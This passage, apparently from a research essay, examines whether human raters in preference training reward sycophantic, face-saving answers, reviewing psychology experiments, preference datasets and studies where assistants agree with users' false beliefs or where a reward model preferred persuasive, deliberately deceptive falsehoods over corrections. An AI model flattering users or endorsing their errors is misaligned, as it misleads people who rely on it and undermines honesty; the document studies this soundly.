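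People may keep quiet about bad news because causing distress makes them uncomfortable, or they may show reluctance so that others don't think them callous. If they are only concerned with how they look to others, a rater working unobserved should have no reason to soften anything.

An experiment that Charles Bond and Evan Anderson published in 1987 supports the display explanation. According to The Decision Lab, participants had to give test results to a test-taker who was secretly working with the researchers. Participants who believed the test-taker could see them through a two-way mirror delivered bad results much more slowly than good ones, while those who believed they were out of sight delivered both equally fast.

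Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, found the opposite. He asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's score on an exam that decided whether the friend would graduate on time. The friend then asked about the score in person, by text or by email. Among the 309 students who correctly recalled how the friend had made contact, average reluctance to share the score was 5.44 out of 7 for a failing score and 2.27 for a passing one. Reluctance was about the same across the three media. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance strongly (a standardised coefficient of 0.79) and fear of blame predicted it weakly (0.12), while fear of making a bad impression did not significantly predict it.

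This is more favourable to the hypothesis about raters, since people could still wish to avoid distressing others when nobody is watching. But the students were imagining a close friend, who would know who had sent the email. They also reported how reluctant they would feel, whereas Bond and Anderson timed what people did.

O'Neal, Levine and Frank (1979), in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, studied a situation closer to a rater's. They left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, each with good or bad news for the addressee. Whoever found a card didn't know the addressee and could throw it away unobserved. People returned more cards with good news than with bad, though only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. So people can be somewhat reluctant to pass on bad news, or eager to pass on good news,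 even when the recipient is a stranger and nobody is watching. However, returning a card takes effort, while a rater has to click on one of the answers anyway.

Eagerness to please would tilt ratings towards praise even if raters had no fear of embarrassment. In one experiment from his dissertation, *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, Dibble (2008) had 114 people report high, medium or low test scores to a stranger. Delay and reluctance both rose roughly linearly as scores fell. If people merely disliked giving bad news, high and medium scores should have produced similar delays. A rater who chooses an answer that gives praise because giving praise is pleasant isn't defending anyone, but her choice trains the reward model in the same way as a defensive one.

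A clear duty to deliver bad news may also reduce avoidance. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who had to tell subordinates whether the company had approved their budget requests. The students delivered refusals face to face significantly more often than by memo or telephone, contrary to what the researchers expected. However, the researchers did not find that the choice of medium depended on whether the news was good or bad. They also recorded only which medium the students chose, not how much they softened the message. Instructions give raters a similar duty, but a rater who prefers the gentler answer can still believe she has fulfilled it.

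Even a rater who sincerely wants to spare the user may be wrong about what the user can bear. Emma Levine and Taya Cohen (2018) asked people to be completely honest, to be kind, or to pay attention to how they communicated in every conversation for three days, and asked other groups only to imagine doing so. UchicagoNews' *People can afford to be more honest than they think* describes two more experiments, in which people honestly discussed difficult personal questions with someone close to them or gave that person negative feedback. In all three experiments, honesty was more pleasant and brought people closer together than people expected. Chicago Booth's *People can handle the truth (more than you think)* says that people significantly overestimated the downsides of honesty.

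Those conversations were mostly between people who already knew each other. Le et al. (2025) also studied honesty within couples, in *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*. A user who asks an assistant one question has much less of a relationship with it that honesty could strengthen.

In *You can't handle the truth!*, Dorison and Minson report four preregistered studies with 1,707 participants, in which people consistently overestimated how threatened the other side of a disagreement felt. They traced this to people's excessive faith in the objectivity of their own views. A rater who is certain that the founder's plan is wrong might likewise assume that hearing so would crush him. She would then choose the soft answer because she mispredicted his reaction, and a company could correct this error by showing her how users actually responded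 to criticism.

### From executives to a lone rater

Argyris's subjects sometimes softened their criticism even without a live audience. In his exercise about the officer Y, top executives wrote imagined conversations with him, and ten of the fifteen eased in to their criticism. If tact is a practised skill that people use without attention, raters might apply it to any text that reads like a conversation. The head of information technology had to hide his softening from his staff, but a rater's reasoning goes untested without any effort on her part, because in the basic form of the task she only has to click and nobody asks her why.

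But a rater has much less to lose than Argyris's executives did. Goffman remarked that someone who will never meet the others again can suffer humiliations that would otherwise make future dealings embarrassing, and a rater corrected by a machine is at least as safe. Of the Model I values, control and winning matter little when nobody is arguing back. Suppressing negative feelings is the one most likely to remain.

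Argyris's evidence may suggest that raters will be frank. His executives spoke tactfully but wrote harsh private thoughts in the left-hand column. A rater's choice is also private, and the assistant does the talking. Goffman noted that people in all societies tend to use go-betweens for delicate business, and an assistant is a convenient one. A rater who thinks the coffee plan is hopeless can choose the blunt answer without saying anything unpleasant herself.

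Researchers could check this by asking the same people to write a reply to the founder and, on another day, to choose between a blunt reply and a soft one. If people who wrote soft replies chose the blunt one, we could infer little about how people rate answers from their tact in conversation.

Raters paid by the task face a pressure that the executives did not. Checking a correction takes time, so a hurried rater may accept whichever answer sounds plausible. Bai and colleagues paid their Upwork raters by the hour and their Mechanical Turk raters by the task. Comparing the two groups on similar requests could show whether haste makes raters more likely to favour agreement, though the groups may have differed in other ways.

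### When the rater wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters might prefer agreement to correction. A rater may favour the more supportive or face-saving answer even when she doesn't share the user's belief, or she may favour the answer that matches her own belief, which they call self-agreement. They reason that if self-agreement matters much, the bias should be strongest in author-coupled rating, where the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that author-coupled rating produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than rating by independent people.

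An example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 30% of people believe that selling more cups will rescue a company that loses money on each one. Suppose also that believers choose the agreeing answer 90% of the time and everyone else chooses it 20% of the time. If the authors of such prompts sincerely hold the belief and rate the answers themselves, agreement wins 90% of comparisons. If independent raters judge the same answers, it wins

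$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41$$

or 41%. The best-fitting score difference falls from ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20 in favour of agreement, to ln(0.41/0.59), about 0.36 in favour of correction. A change in who does the rating reverses what the reward model learns, although nobody in the example cares about face.

If raters are protecting their own face, ratings should change in the same direction as under honest error, because an author has her own mistake to defend. So confirming the conjecture would not separate defensiveness from honest error. A bias that comes from protecting an imagined user should persist even among independent raters who know the truth. Author-coupling might even make ratings more honest in some cases, since someone about to put her savings into a coffee company has more reason than a stranger to want the error found.

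Bai and colleagues report that raters for Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data judged answers to prompts they had written themselves, a detail that accounts of RLHF often omit. A typical conversation included about four comparisons. Late in the project, some Upwork raters could also rewrite a response, and the researchers stored the edited version as the better one. The harmlessness data came from the same kind of conversation, but workers marked the worse response, so their choices cannot show a preference for agreement in the same way.

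These workers may often have had little at stake, though. Anthropic invited them to discuss plans and decisions, among many other things, and generally discouraged repetition. Because they had to keep finding new topics for paid conversations, they probably invented some of them, and a worker who has just made up a coffee company loses little when the assistant harshly criticizes it. Bai and colleagues do not report how many requests were sincere.

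Bai and colleagues did, however, collect ratings that could help test the conjecture. Workers reviewed each other's conversations and rated the same pairs of responses that the original worker had already judged. Researchers could select the pairs in which one response agreed with the original worker's mistake and the other corrected it, and see whether the original workers chose agreement more often than the reviewers did. Bai and colleagues used the reviews only to look for a measure of quality and report no such comparison.

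### Five reasons for one choice

A mixed pair is a preference pair in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Suppose the founder of a coffee delivery company writes that he sells each cup for five dollars, pays one dollar for the coffee and pays a courier a fixed six dollars per cup. He says the company will become profitable once it sells enough, and asks for help with the launch. Answer A agrees that volume will bring profit and drafts a cheerful launch plan. Answer B explains that he loses two dollars on every cup, so selling more will increase the loss, and advises him to renegotiate the courier's fee first. If the rater chooses A, it could be for any of at least five reasons.

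| Reason for choosing A | What the rater might think | What should make her switch to B |
|---|---|---|
| Saving face | B is right, but it makes the founder look foolish | Learning that the plan is a textbook exercise |
| Sharing the error | Businesses become profitable as they grow, so A is right | Seeing the arithmetic worked out |
| Not knowing the facts | Both sound plausible, and A is quicker to accept | Seeing the arithmetic, or getting paid time to check it |
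| Liking the prose | A is better written | Reading both answers in the same style |
| Judging that kindness helps more | B is right, but he needs encouragement today | Learning that he is about to sign a contract |

Researchers could ask a short question after the choice to help tell raters who share the founder's mistaken belief from those who never checked it. If asked what happens to the company's profit when sales double, a rater who shares the belief will confidently say it improves, while one who never checked should say she is unsure. Asking before the choice would be risky because the question might prompt her to do the arithmetic.

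Researchers could measure the other reasons by randomly assigning raters to different versions of the task. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters choose A in the ordinary version, 45 when the instructions include the worked arithmetic, and 30 when the instructions also say that the plan comes from a textbook. In a reward model, these rates correspond to score differences in favour of A of 0.41, −0.20 and −0.85. The arithmetic accounts for a drop of about 0.61 and the textbook label for another 0.65. The 30 who still choose A may prefer its prose. If the reward model were trained only on the ordinary version, it would fit the 0.41 difference, with no way to tell how much of it came from bad arithmetic.

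Style is hard to rule out as the reason for a rater's choice without also removing some of the face-saving, because warmth is part of both. One solution is to make both answers equally warm. B could praise the founder's energy first, then state the loss as plainly as before. Raters who switch to B after this change wanted a kinder tone, which an honest assistant can provide. Those who still prefer A either find the correction itself unwelcome or have some other reason.

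The textbook label cannot separate face-saving from considered kindness, because a textbook has no face to save and no welfare to consider. Levine's research on when people approve of kind lies suggests a better test. She told Chicago Booth's magazine that what matters is how far the truth "actually provides instrumental value". In the magazine's example, most people would tell a colleague what they really thought of his outfit if he asked the day before a presentation, when he still had time to change.

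In the coffee company example, half the raters could read that the founder will sign the courier's contract tomorrow. The other half could read that he closed the company last year, has no plans for another, and still believes it would have succeeded with more sales. A rater concerned with his welfare should choose the correction if he is about to sign, and may reasonably choose comfort if the company has closed. A rater who is mainly avoiding embarrassment should find the correction awkward in both cases and choose A, the comforting answer, even when it will cost the founder money.

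To find out whose embarrassment a rater is avoiding, researchers could also vary who wrote the plan. Raters could judge answers to their own plan, a stranger's plan with the same error, or a plan they knew was wrong but had been told to submit under their own name. Raters in the third group would be presented as the plan's authors without having made its mistake. If they favoured answer A no more than raters of the stranger's plan did, while people judging their own plans favoured it much more, the difference would come from believing in the plan or caring about it, not just from being named as its author. Showing the real authors the worked arithmetic would help to separate belief from pride, but imperfectly, because it would also reveal their mistake before they chose an answer.

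A rater may knowingly protect the founder in a way that harms him, so researchers would also have to ask her why she chose A. Her answer would be evidence of defensive reasoning only if she can do the arithmetic but still sincerely says that A is more accurate or more useful.

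## What people say they want from an assistant, what they rate highly, and whether they notice

Raters rarely leave a record of their own values, so the best evidence of what people say they value comes from a survey of other crowd workers. For the PRISM dataset, researchers asked 1,500 English speakers in 75 countries to imagine instructing an AI language model and to describe in a few sentences how it should and should not behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the answers by the values they expressed.

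Truthfulness came first, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Kindness, friendliness and support, grouped as one category, came to 23%, and usefulness and politeness to 22% each. People also commonly asked the assistant to admit when it was unsure. One wrote that if it did not know an answer, it should not "make one up". Someone who sincerely wanted this might have preferred the apology about US elections, which Anthropic's reward model scored below a fluent answer with false numbers.

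The percentages are approximate, because two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People wrote whatever came to mind first, in 40 words on average, so those who left out truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

Those who did ask for truthfulness mostly used words like "factual" or "accurate", which describe what an assistant says about the world. The hypothesis depends on a stronger claim, that raters say they want frankness about a user's mistakes and weak work. Some respondents did want the truth even if "it hurts", but Coelho and Hale did not count them separately. A person could sincerely ask for correct dates and statistics without having considered whether an assistant should tell a founder that his coffee company will fail.

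Other people openly asked for comfort. One wanted the assistant to "validate why I may feel certain ways", and another thought that "a false compassion would go a long way". If they rated a face-saving answer highly, their ratings would match what they said they wanted. The mix of preferences among raters also depends on whom a company recruits. In an exploratory analysis, people with graduate or professional degrees asked for truthfulness about 11 percentage points more often than others, and for politeness about 11 points less often.

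Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked the facts in 50 PRISM conversations, in which people had chosen between answers from different models. They found twelve answers that made factual claims, nine of which contained errors, and two cases in which the user picked the option with the most mistakes. They suggest that users can unknowingly make a model less truthful by choosing such answers. But two cases are very few, and users not knowing about the errors is enough to explain them. A participant who knew a lot about Italian comics did notice the model inventing things. Another dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda, which looks like a preference for their own beliefs rather than an attempt to protect anyone's dignity.

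### What people reward in conversation

Several experiments have tested how people rate assistants that agree with them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of one OpenAI model by changing its instructions. They told the "objective" version to correct errors directly and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence. They told the "soft-sycophantic" version to begin with agreement and raise concerns gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" version never to say that the user was wrong. The baseline had no extra instructions.

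The instructions changed how easily the model gave in to pressure. When a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer to questions that invite common misconceptions, the objective version ended up correct 82% of the time, the baseline 60%, the soft version 45% and the hard version 9%. On ordinary knowledge questions without pressure, all four scored between 53% and 54%.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the baseline averaged 4.41 and 4.26. People also found the objective version less respectful than each of the others. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the baseline on any of these measures.

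The objective version differed most from the baseline in ratings of whether the assistant had treated the participant's viewpoint respectfully. The gap was 0.78 points after statistical adjustment, compared with 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. This would make sense if people were reacting to a loss of face. However, the objective version also had instructions to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, while the sycophantic ones had instructions to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of disagreement and tone.

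They also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The question of a four-day week has no correct answer, so participants who marked down the objective version were not choosing a falsehood over a truth. They may have disliked having to argue. People became less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions. Those who got the objective version's blunter feedback added the most words, but a language model that graded the emails found no significant difference in final quality, so the bluntness had no clear benefit for them.

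In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that did more to separate tone from agreement. They chose four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all cases in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each of the 804 participants imagined being the writer of one dispute and read an AI response that either took the writer's side or followed the forum's verdict. Both kinds of response came in a friendly and a machine-like version.

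Participants rated the quality of the agreeing responses 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use the model again. Agreeing and disagreeing responses both appeared in both styles, so warm wording alone cannot explain this. Friendly wording reduced the effect of agreement on willingness to use the model again, though this result was only just significant. A company might recover part of the difference by making corrections kinder.

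In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The increases were again 9% and 13%. But this time the researchers had told the comparison model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. People can reasonably give such a model lower marks, so the first experiment is better evidence that they prefer agreement to a fair verdict. *Science* published the research in 2026.

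Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favour agreement more strongly when they judge answers to their own prompts. In the two experiments, agreement raised the quality rating on a seven-point scale by 0.64 points when people read about a stranger's dispute and by 0.46 when they discussed their own. This does not support the conjecture, but it is at most weak evidence against it, because the readers had been told to put themselves in the stranger's place and the two groups saw different kinds of disagreement.

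For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to describe a personal situation, discuss it briefly with three unlabelled assistants, and choose the one they would most like to continue with. One assistant affirmed the user's views, one challenged them, and one stayed neutral. All three had the same instructions about tone and formatting, and the researchers used a second model to remove any leftover validation from the neutral assistant's answers.

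The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. If the other two had split the rest equally, its odds against either of them would have been 54.6 to 22.7. In a reward model, those odds correspond to a score difference of about 0.88, roughly twice the 0.41 in the coffee example. Still, nearly half of the participants preferred an assistant that did not affirm them.

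People who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said its advice was the most objective. This counts against the claim that people hide such motives from themselves, because the participants who chose comfort gave comfort as their reason. But the researchers had asked participants which assistant they wanted to keep talking to, not which answer was more helpful and honest, so those who chose comfort were not violating a standard they claimed to apply.

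The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were less clear about what they had received. They described the sycophantic model as "objective" and "fair", and mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had used the non-sycophantic model. This looks more like the third claim of the hypothesis, that people find respectable grounds for a comfortable choice. A simpler explanation is that each participant used only one version and never saw it take the opposite side for someone else, so they had no easy way to discover that it would agree with anybody.

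In a separate study of 228 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants asked about support from an AI system rated emotional support and reassurance as less important than those asked about support from someone close to them. Both groups valued practical information about equally. Yet most people in the choice experiment preferred the sycophantic assistant because it made them feel understood. In a three-week study with twelve conversations per person, users of the sycophantic assistant also consistently found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral and challenging assistants did.

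### Whether people want more agreement than they already get

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found a contrary result in a much larger experiment. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of thirty, such as dividing money between a savings account and a fund, or deciding how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or neither, and then made their decision. About 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

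Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant. For a few participants, that choice actually took effect. These effects are tiny compared with the 0.18 points by which participants rated the newer of the two models behind the chatbots more useful than the older one. Still, the data cover about 10,000 conversations, so a substantial preference for more flattery should have shown up.

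The experiments seem to conflict until one looks at what each compared.

| Experiment | Less agreeable assistant | More agreeable assistant | Which one people favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | Told to condemn the user's actions | About as affirming as commercial models | More agreeable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral or challenging | Told to affirm | More agreeable |
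| Naveed and Fain | Told to correct errors directly | Default | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Default | Told to agree | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Designed to resemble ordinary assistants | Told to encourage the user's leaning | Less agreeable, very slightly |

The results are consistent if approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of current assistants, then flattens or dips. Naveed and Fain's estimates follow this pattern. Satisfaction with the objective version was 0.64 points lower than with the baseline, 0.47 lower than with the soft sycophantic version and 0.52 lower than with the hard one. The two sycophantic versions therefore scored about 0.17 and 0.12 points below the baseline, although differences that small could be due to chance.

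Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have adjusted their models to give the amount of validation people like. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, and every one raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. Nearly three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and sycophancy showed no significant upward trend after 2024.

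Training on human preferences should bring an assistant close to the behaviour people like best, whatever their reasons. If people's preferences peak near an assistant's default behaviour, that would therefore be consistent with raters who reason defensively, but also with raters who openly value warmth and companies that follow user feedback. People may also prefer the kind of assistant they are used to.

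Some of the dip beyond the default may be a reaction to a less useful chatbot rather than to flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot mentioned fewer objective facts and gave the right answer less often on tasks that had one. To locate the peak properly, researchers would have to vary agreement in small steps, from blunt to fawning, while keeping the facts and tone the same.

The subject of the conversation may matter too. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks involved real money, and a chatbot could disagree about an investment without suggesting that the user was a bad person. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues covered quarrels and other personal matters, where disagreement is more likely to hurt. Protecting face should matter more there, and people in those experiments clearly favoured agreement. But the less agreeable assistants in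 those experiments were also further from the default, so the subject may not explain the difference in results.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants do not seem to have taken agreement at face value. In the experiment, the ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Yet 82% of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed predicted that advice from a sycophantic chatbot would push such people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people expect some flattery and discount it, which fits their finding that decisions converged more among people who used AI at least weekly. If raters did the same, they might knowingly reward a flattering answer for its information or its pleasant manner.

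All of these experiments recruited participants through Prolific, an online marketplace similar to those where Anthropic found its 2022 raters. But the participants were acting as users, judging an assistant after talking or reading about a personal or practical problem. They usually had no second answer to compare, and they had not been asked to favour honesty. The experiments are most directly relevant where companies train on feedback from users, as OpenAI has done, because the users are then the raters.

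### Comparing words and ratings in the same people

A survey of one group and an experiment on another cannot show whether any one person's choices conflict with what they say they want. Suppose that 49% of a population asks for truthfulness and 54.6% chooses a sycophantic assistant. The overlap could be as small as 3.6%, since the percentages add up to 103.6, or as large as 49%, if everyone who asked for truthfulness also chose the sycophantic assistant. Only the larger overlap would look like the gap that Argyris described; the smaller would be a difference of taste between people.

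*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares the qualities people say they care about with the answers they reward. The match between stated priorities and ratings was close to zero on average when the researchers measured those qualities using text features designed to represent them, but positive when they used other participants' impressions of the answers.

A rater may say she values honesty, yet give ratings that don't follow a researcher's measure of it, such as a count of phrases like "I'm not certain". She may still be rewarding honesty consistently if she thinks of it as getting the facts right, or as not hiding bad news. Part of the apparent gap between what she says she values and what she rewards would then come from the researcher's measure. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reports that most of its text measures corresponded only weakly to the impressions they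 were meant to approximate.

Other people's impressions can also be unreliable, because everyone may be misled in the same way. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants called a model "fair" even though the researchers had told it to take the participants' side. If most people mistake flattery for honesty, a rater who rewards flattery will appear to reward honesty, and her ratings will match what she says she wants. Researchers can avoid this by using mixed pairs, in which they know beforehand that one answer corrects the user's error and the other agrees with it. They could then ask each rater how important such corrections are, how honest each answer seems and which answer is better. A rater who thinks the agreeing answer is more honest is mistaken. If she recognises that the correction is more honest and says that honesty matters most, but still prefers the agreeing answer, she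 isn't following the standard she professes.

The same research offers some evidence that people's requests and ratings can match on simple matters. Requests for shorter or longer answers tracked the weight participants gave to length. But length is easy to see, and few people would be embarrassed to admit that they like short answers. Argyris's theory predicts a gap between requests and ratings where honesty becomes uncomfortable, so agreement about length doesn't count against it.

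### Failing to recognise one's own choice

Another part of the hypothesis is that raters do not know why they choose face-saving answers. The closest experiment, in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), tested how well raters know their own choices, using a method from research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. In the original 2005 experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the photograph. When the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph, participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of cases.

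Wu gave 50 people twenty pairs of answers each from Anthropic's 2022 dataset and asked them to select the better answer in each pair. After half of the choices, a new page showed the selected answer alone, and the participant had to justify selecting it. Four of these pages instead showed the answer that the participant had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. One participant had chosen an answer that explained the name "morning star" by the brightness of Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant justified the choice by praising this answer's "specific and accurate information".

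People may have been partly aware of the swap in some of the 91% of cases counted as undetected. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written justification explicitly said that the answer was not the one selected. Some of the other justifications drew on the answer the participant had really chosen, so those participants had retained something of their original choice. About 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The questionnaire may have prompted them to work it out, or they may have noticed earlier, assumed that the website had made an error, and decided not to make trouble with the person paying them. In the second case, their silence would have been a little like the face-saving that Argyris studied.

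People probably also pay less attention to choices that mean little to them. Wu notes that participants in earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes detected between a third and half of the changes. A rater has no reason to care much about answers on the morning star. She might be quicker to notice a swap between two answers about her own business plan, where she would also have the most to defend.

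The experiment makes asking raters why they chose as they did a weaker test of the hypothesis. If someone can fluently justify an answer she rejected, her justification for an answer she did choose may not be the real reason either. A note such as "better tone" or "more constructive" could be an accurate report, a guess or an excuse. To tell which, researchers need experiments that change one feature of the task at a time.

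But people can have poor access to their reasons without being defensive. Nothing about the morning star threatened anyone, and the participants still gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Wu found something similar in AI judges, which presumably have no embarrassment to avoid. When told that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, most of the fifteen language models nearly always objected, as long as their earlier reasoning was still visible. When only the choice was visible, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%.

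A version of the experiment with mixed pairs could test for a motive. Some pages would present the correction as the choice of raters who had picked the agreeing answer, and others would do the reverse. A rater who wants to think of herself as honest should accept credit for a correction she did not choose, but object to being told she chose flattery. Simple forgetfulness should affect both kinds of swap equally. Since more careful raters may choose corrections more often, the researchers would also need pairs in which the error embarrasses nobody. If the difference between swaps appeared only when the correction was embarrassing, carelessness would be a poor explanation.

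### Ratings without a settled preference

A rater may have no preference to remember. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because people give them to have something to answer, without holding an opinion. Later work on constructed preferences found that people often do have relevant feelings and values but form a judgement on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.

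Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in the PRISM dataset in which the same person had scored two identical or very similar exchanges on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of these cases. The share for the median participant was higher, at 56%, presumably because people who had rated many such exchanges were more consistent. One participant gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions.

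The researchers then classified 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences and four to problems such as careless reading. The remaining one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion. They had picked these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the results do not show that most ratings in PRISM are empty. The classification also relied on their judgement about whether an exchange gave people anything to have an opinion about.

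One of the constructed preferences concerned evasive hedging. Asked to rate a model's neutral answer to whether Kanye West was a good role model, the same participant gave it 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on how the participant looked at it. Training on the first score would encourage such answers more than training on the second, although the participant's values need not have changed in between.

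People are also inconsistent when they choose between two answers, not only when they score answers on a long scale. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten people compared pairs of answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first found one answer much better, and 59% when they had found it only slightly better.

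At least two very different patterns could produce 68%. Leave aside the option of calling the answers equal, and suppose that everyone has a mild preference and chooses their favourite with probability p each time. They will then choose the same answer twice with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.68$$

which gives p = 0.8. Alternatively, people may have a firm preference in 36% of comparisons and guess in the other 64%. Half of the guesses will match by luck, and 36% plus 32% is again 68%. Repeating the task once cannot distinguish widespread mild preferences from a mixture of firm preferences and guesses.

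Guesses could hide how strongly raters' other choices favour flattery, though guessing alone would not train an assistant to flatter. Suppose raters pick the softer answer 70% of the time in the 36% of choices that reflect a real preference, and guess in the rest. The softer answer then wins about 57% of all comparisons. The reward model would learn to score it about 0.29 higher, instead of the 0.85 it would learn from the real preferences alone.

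Constructed preferences alone could bias raters towards face-saving answers. When a rater reads a blunt reply to a hopeful founder, the founder's disappointment may be easier to imagine than his bank balance a year later. If most raters imagine the disappointment first, they will tend to choose the softer answer. They may also be unable to explain why, since they had no settled view to report. But none of them would be following a hidden rule of the kind Argyris called a theory-in-use.

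The two accounts make different predictions. A rater with a theory-in-use of sparing people embarrassment should make similar choices next week, even if the plans and wording are different. If she constructs her preference on the spot, a small change in what she thinks about first could reverse it. Before raters compare the answers, researchers could ask some of them to estimate the founder's savings after a year and others to imagine his face as he reads the answers. If this changed their choices a lot, their preferences would depend more on what they had just thought about than on a fixed habit of defence.

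## Agreement and face-saving in preference datasets

Experiments on a few hundred people suggest what raters might reward, while preference datasets record tens of thousands of choices raters made. These datasets can show whether raters favoured agreeable and gentle answers, and whether they did so when the user was wrong. They can't show what raters said they valued, or whether they noticed that their choices conflicted with it. There are too many answers to read by hand, so the main studies all used a language model to label them.

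### Describing choices by features

In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that five AI assistants praised work more when the user claimed to like it, and sometimes apologised for correct answers. To see whether human ratings might be responsible, they drew 15,000 pairs at random from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's 2022 dataset.

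For each pair, they asked GPT-4 which answer was more truthful, which was more polite, which agreed better with the user's beliefs and biases, and so on. GPT-4 could also say that the two were about equal. The replies turned each pair into a list of 23 features, each with the value +1, 0 or −1. The researchers then estimated how much weight each feature carried in the raters' choices:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

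Here φᵢ is the value of feature i and αᵢ is its weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the difference in scores calculated from named features. With this short list of features, the fitted formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, almost as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, which predicted about 72%.

Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, though an authoritative tone predicted more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chances. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score difference of 0.24, a little over half the 0.41 in the coffee example.

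The list also included empathy, politeness, friendliness and optimism, so a preference for warm language should not explain the effect of agreement if GPT-4 judged warmth accurately. But the formula gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. Agreeing that Paris is the capital of France counts the same as agreeing that Lyon is. The separate truthfulness feature corrects for this only where GPT-4 could tell which answer was true.

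### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also used 266 misconceptions to build mixed pairs, each containing an agreeing answer and a correction. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. To produce the agreeing answers, the researchers told a model to deceive people with subtle, persuasive arguments, sampled 4,096 attempts and used a reward model to pick the best. Bare corrections said only something like "I don't think that's right", while explained corrections gave reasons.

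The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred a persuasive falsehood to a bare correction 95% of the time. A good judge might also mark down a bare correction, because it offers no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually preferred it to the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the falsehood 45% of the time.

The researchers then showed each pair of falsehood and explained correction to five crowd workers. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had not written the prompts and had been instructed not to look anything up, so a worker who chose a falsehood may simply have believed it.

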